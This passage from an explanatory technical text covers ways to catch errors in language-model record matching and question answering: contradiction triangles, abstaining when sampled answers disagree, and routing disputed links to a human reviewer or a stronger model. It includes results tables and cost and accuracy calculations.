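$$p_{AB}\,p_{BC}(1-p_{CA}) + p_{BC}\,p_{CA}(1-p_{AB}) + p_{CA}\,p_{AB}(1-p_{BC})$$

The score is highest for confident contradictions. Match probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 give a score of 0.78, while three consistent matches at 0.95 give 0.14 and three undecided pairs at 0.5 give 0.38.

Okayama and colleagues had people label the pairs in the 100 highest-scoring triangles, then used the labels to train GPT-4o mini further. They compared this with training on the same number of pairs chosen either at random or because their probabilities were closest to 0.5. The table gives F1 in percent, and the last column gives the number of contradictory triangles in the training data.

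| Dataset | No training | Random pairs | Least certain pairs | Pairs from triangles | Contradictory triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.5 | 98.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 418 |
| Library records | 98.9 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 295 |
| Music | 96.8 | 98.3 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 304 |
| Amazon and Walmart products | 81.8 | 71.7 | 94.6 | 88.6 | 20 |
| Other web products | 61.0 | 54.2 | 63.0 | 68.2 | 2,089 |

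Triangles did clearly better than the least certain pairs on one dataset, about the same or slightly better on three, and clearly worse on the Amazon and Walmart dataset, which had few groups of matching records and so few contradictions to find. These scores come from a single run and measure how useful the labels were for training, not what share of the original errors the triangles exposed.

In the datasets where the model was most accurate, most contradictions came from a missed match, so a reviewer with little time could start with the pair the model labeled different.

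The check works only where decisions are connected, and it can miss errors that are consistent with each other. A system that uses a solver to remove contradictions should record them first, because the solver's output no longer shows where they were.

### Abstaining

When the samples disagree, a system can abstain. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on trivia questions. The model gave a greedy answer and then several samples at a temperature of 1. The system returned the greedy answer if at least half of the samples supported it, and otherwise abstained. The table gives percentages of all questions. The last column, calculated from the others, is the number of wrong answers avoided for each right answer lost.

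| Model | Right, always answering | Right, abstaining | Wrong, always answering | Wrong, abstaining | Wrong avoided per right lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 | 74.0 | 22.0 | 11.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 54.9 | 32.2 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 | 14.8 | 40.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 | 58.4 | 14.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

The same threshold was a good trade-off for Gemma but a poor one for Llama. The matching step may explain part of the difference, because Altinisik and colleagues observed that smaller Qwen and Llama models often could not reliably judge whether two answers agreed. A program that compares database identifiers would avoid that problem.

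Altinisik and colleagues also trained the models to question their own answers before replying. In one version, Qwen2.5-3B answered 50.0% of questions correctly and 13.7% incorrectly, a far better balance than abstaining by vote. For Gemma-2-9B, the training made little difference compared with the vote (74.3% right and 9.7% wrong).

Their definition of recall counts as misses only the right answers that the original model gave and the new system withheld, so Gemma-2-9B has a recall of 94.3% with voting although it answers only 74.0% of the questions correctly. This measure is useful for comparing systems built on the same model, but it leaves out the questions that the original model didn't answer correctly.

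The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong link does compared with the good a right one does. If a right link does $b$ units of good, a wrong one does $h$ units of harm and a missing one does neither, returning a link is worthwhile when its chance of being right exceeds $h/(b+h)$. If a wrong link does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the minimum chance is 80%, and in the example with 1,000 links, the system would return only the unanimous ones. If the harm and good are equal, the minimum is 50%, and the system would also return those with strong agreement.

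### Sending disagreements to a person

A reviewer finds errors fastest where agreement is weakest. Among the 1,000 links, the reviewer would find one error for every 1.7 links checked in the weak group, 3.3 in the strong group and 12.5 in the unanimous group. If the reviewer is always right, checking the 150 weak links raises accuracy from 78.7% to 87.7%, and checking all 400 disputed links raises it to 95.2%, leaving only the 48 errors in the unanimous group.

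Bono and colleagues simulated this kind of review with their table cells. For every model, correcting the most uncertain cells first improved accuracy much more than correcting random ones, and the first corrections helped most. They assumed that the reviewer is always right, which makes review look better than it is.

Suppose instead that the reviewer works without seeing the model's answer and is right 90% of the time at every level of agreement. Reviewing only the 400 disputed links then gives an overall accuracy of 91.2%. Reviewing all 1,000 gives 90%, because the reviewer is less accurate than the model on unanimous links. A small random sample of unanimous links is still worth checking, since that is the only way to notice if their error rate rises.

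### Sending disagreements to a stronger model

A stronger model will usually be less accurate on disputed links than overall, because those links tend to be harder. Suppose it is right on 84% of all 1,000 links, but on only 65% of the 400 disputed ones. Sending it only the disputed links raises the system's accuracy from 78.7% to 81.2%. Using it for every link would give 84%, because it would also correct some of the unanimous errors.

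Referral can also cost more than using the stronger model for everything. If the smaller model votes with five samples per link and a call to the stronger model costs as much as five small calls, voting on all 1,000 links and referring 400 of them costs as much as 7,000 small calls. Using the stronger model for every link costs as much as 5,000. With the same number of samples and referrals, referral is cheaper only when a call to the stronger model costs more than about eight times as much as a small call.
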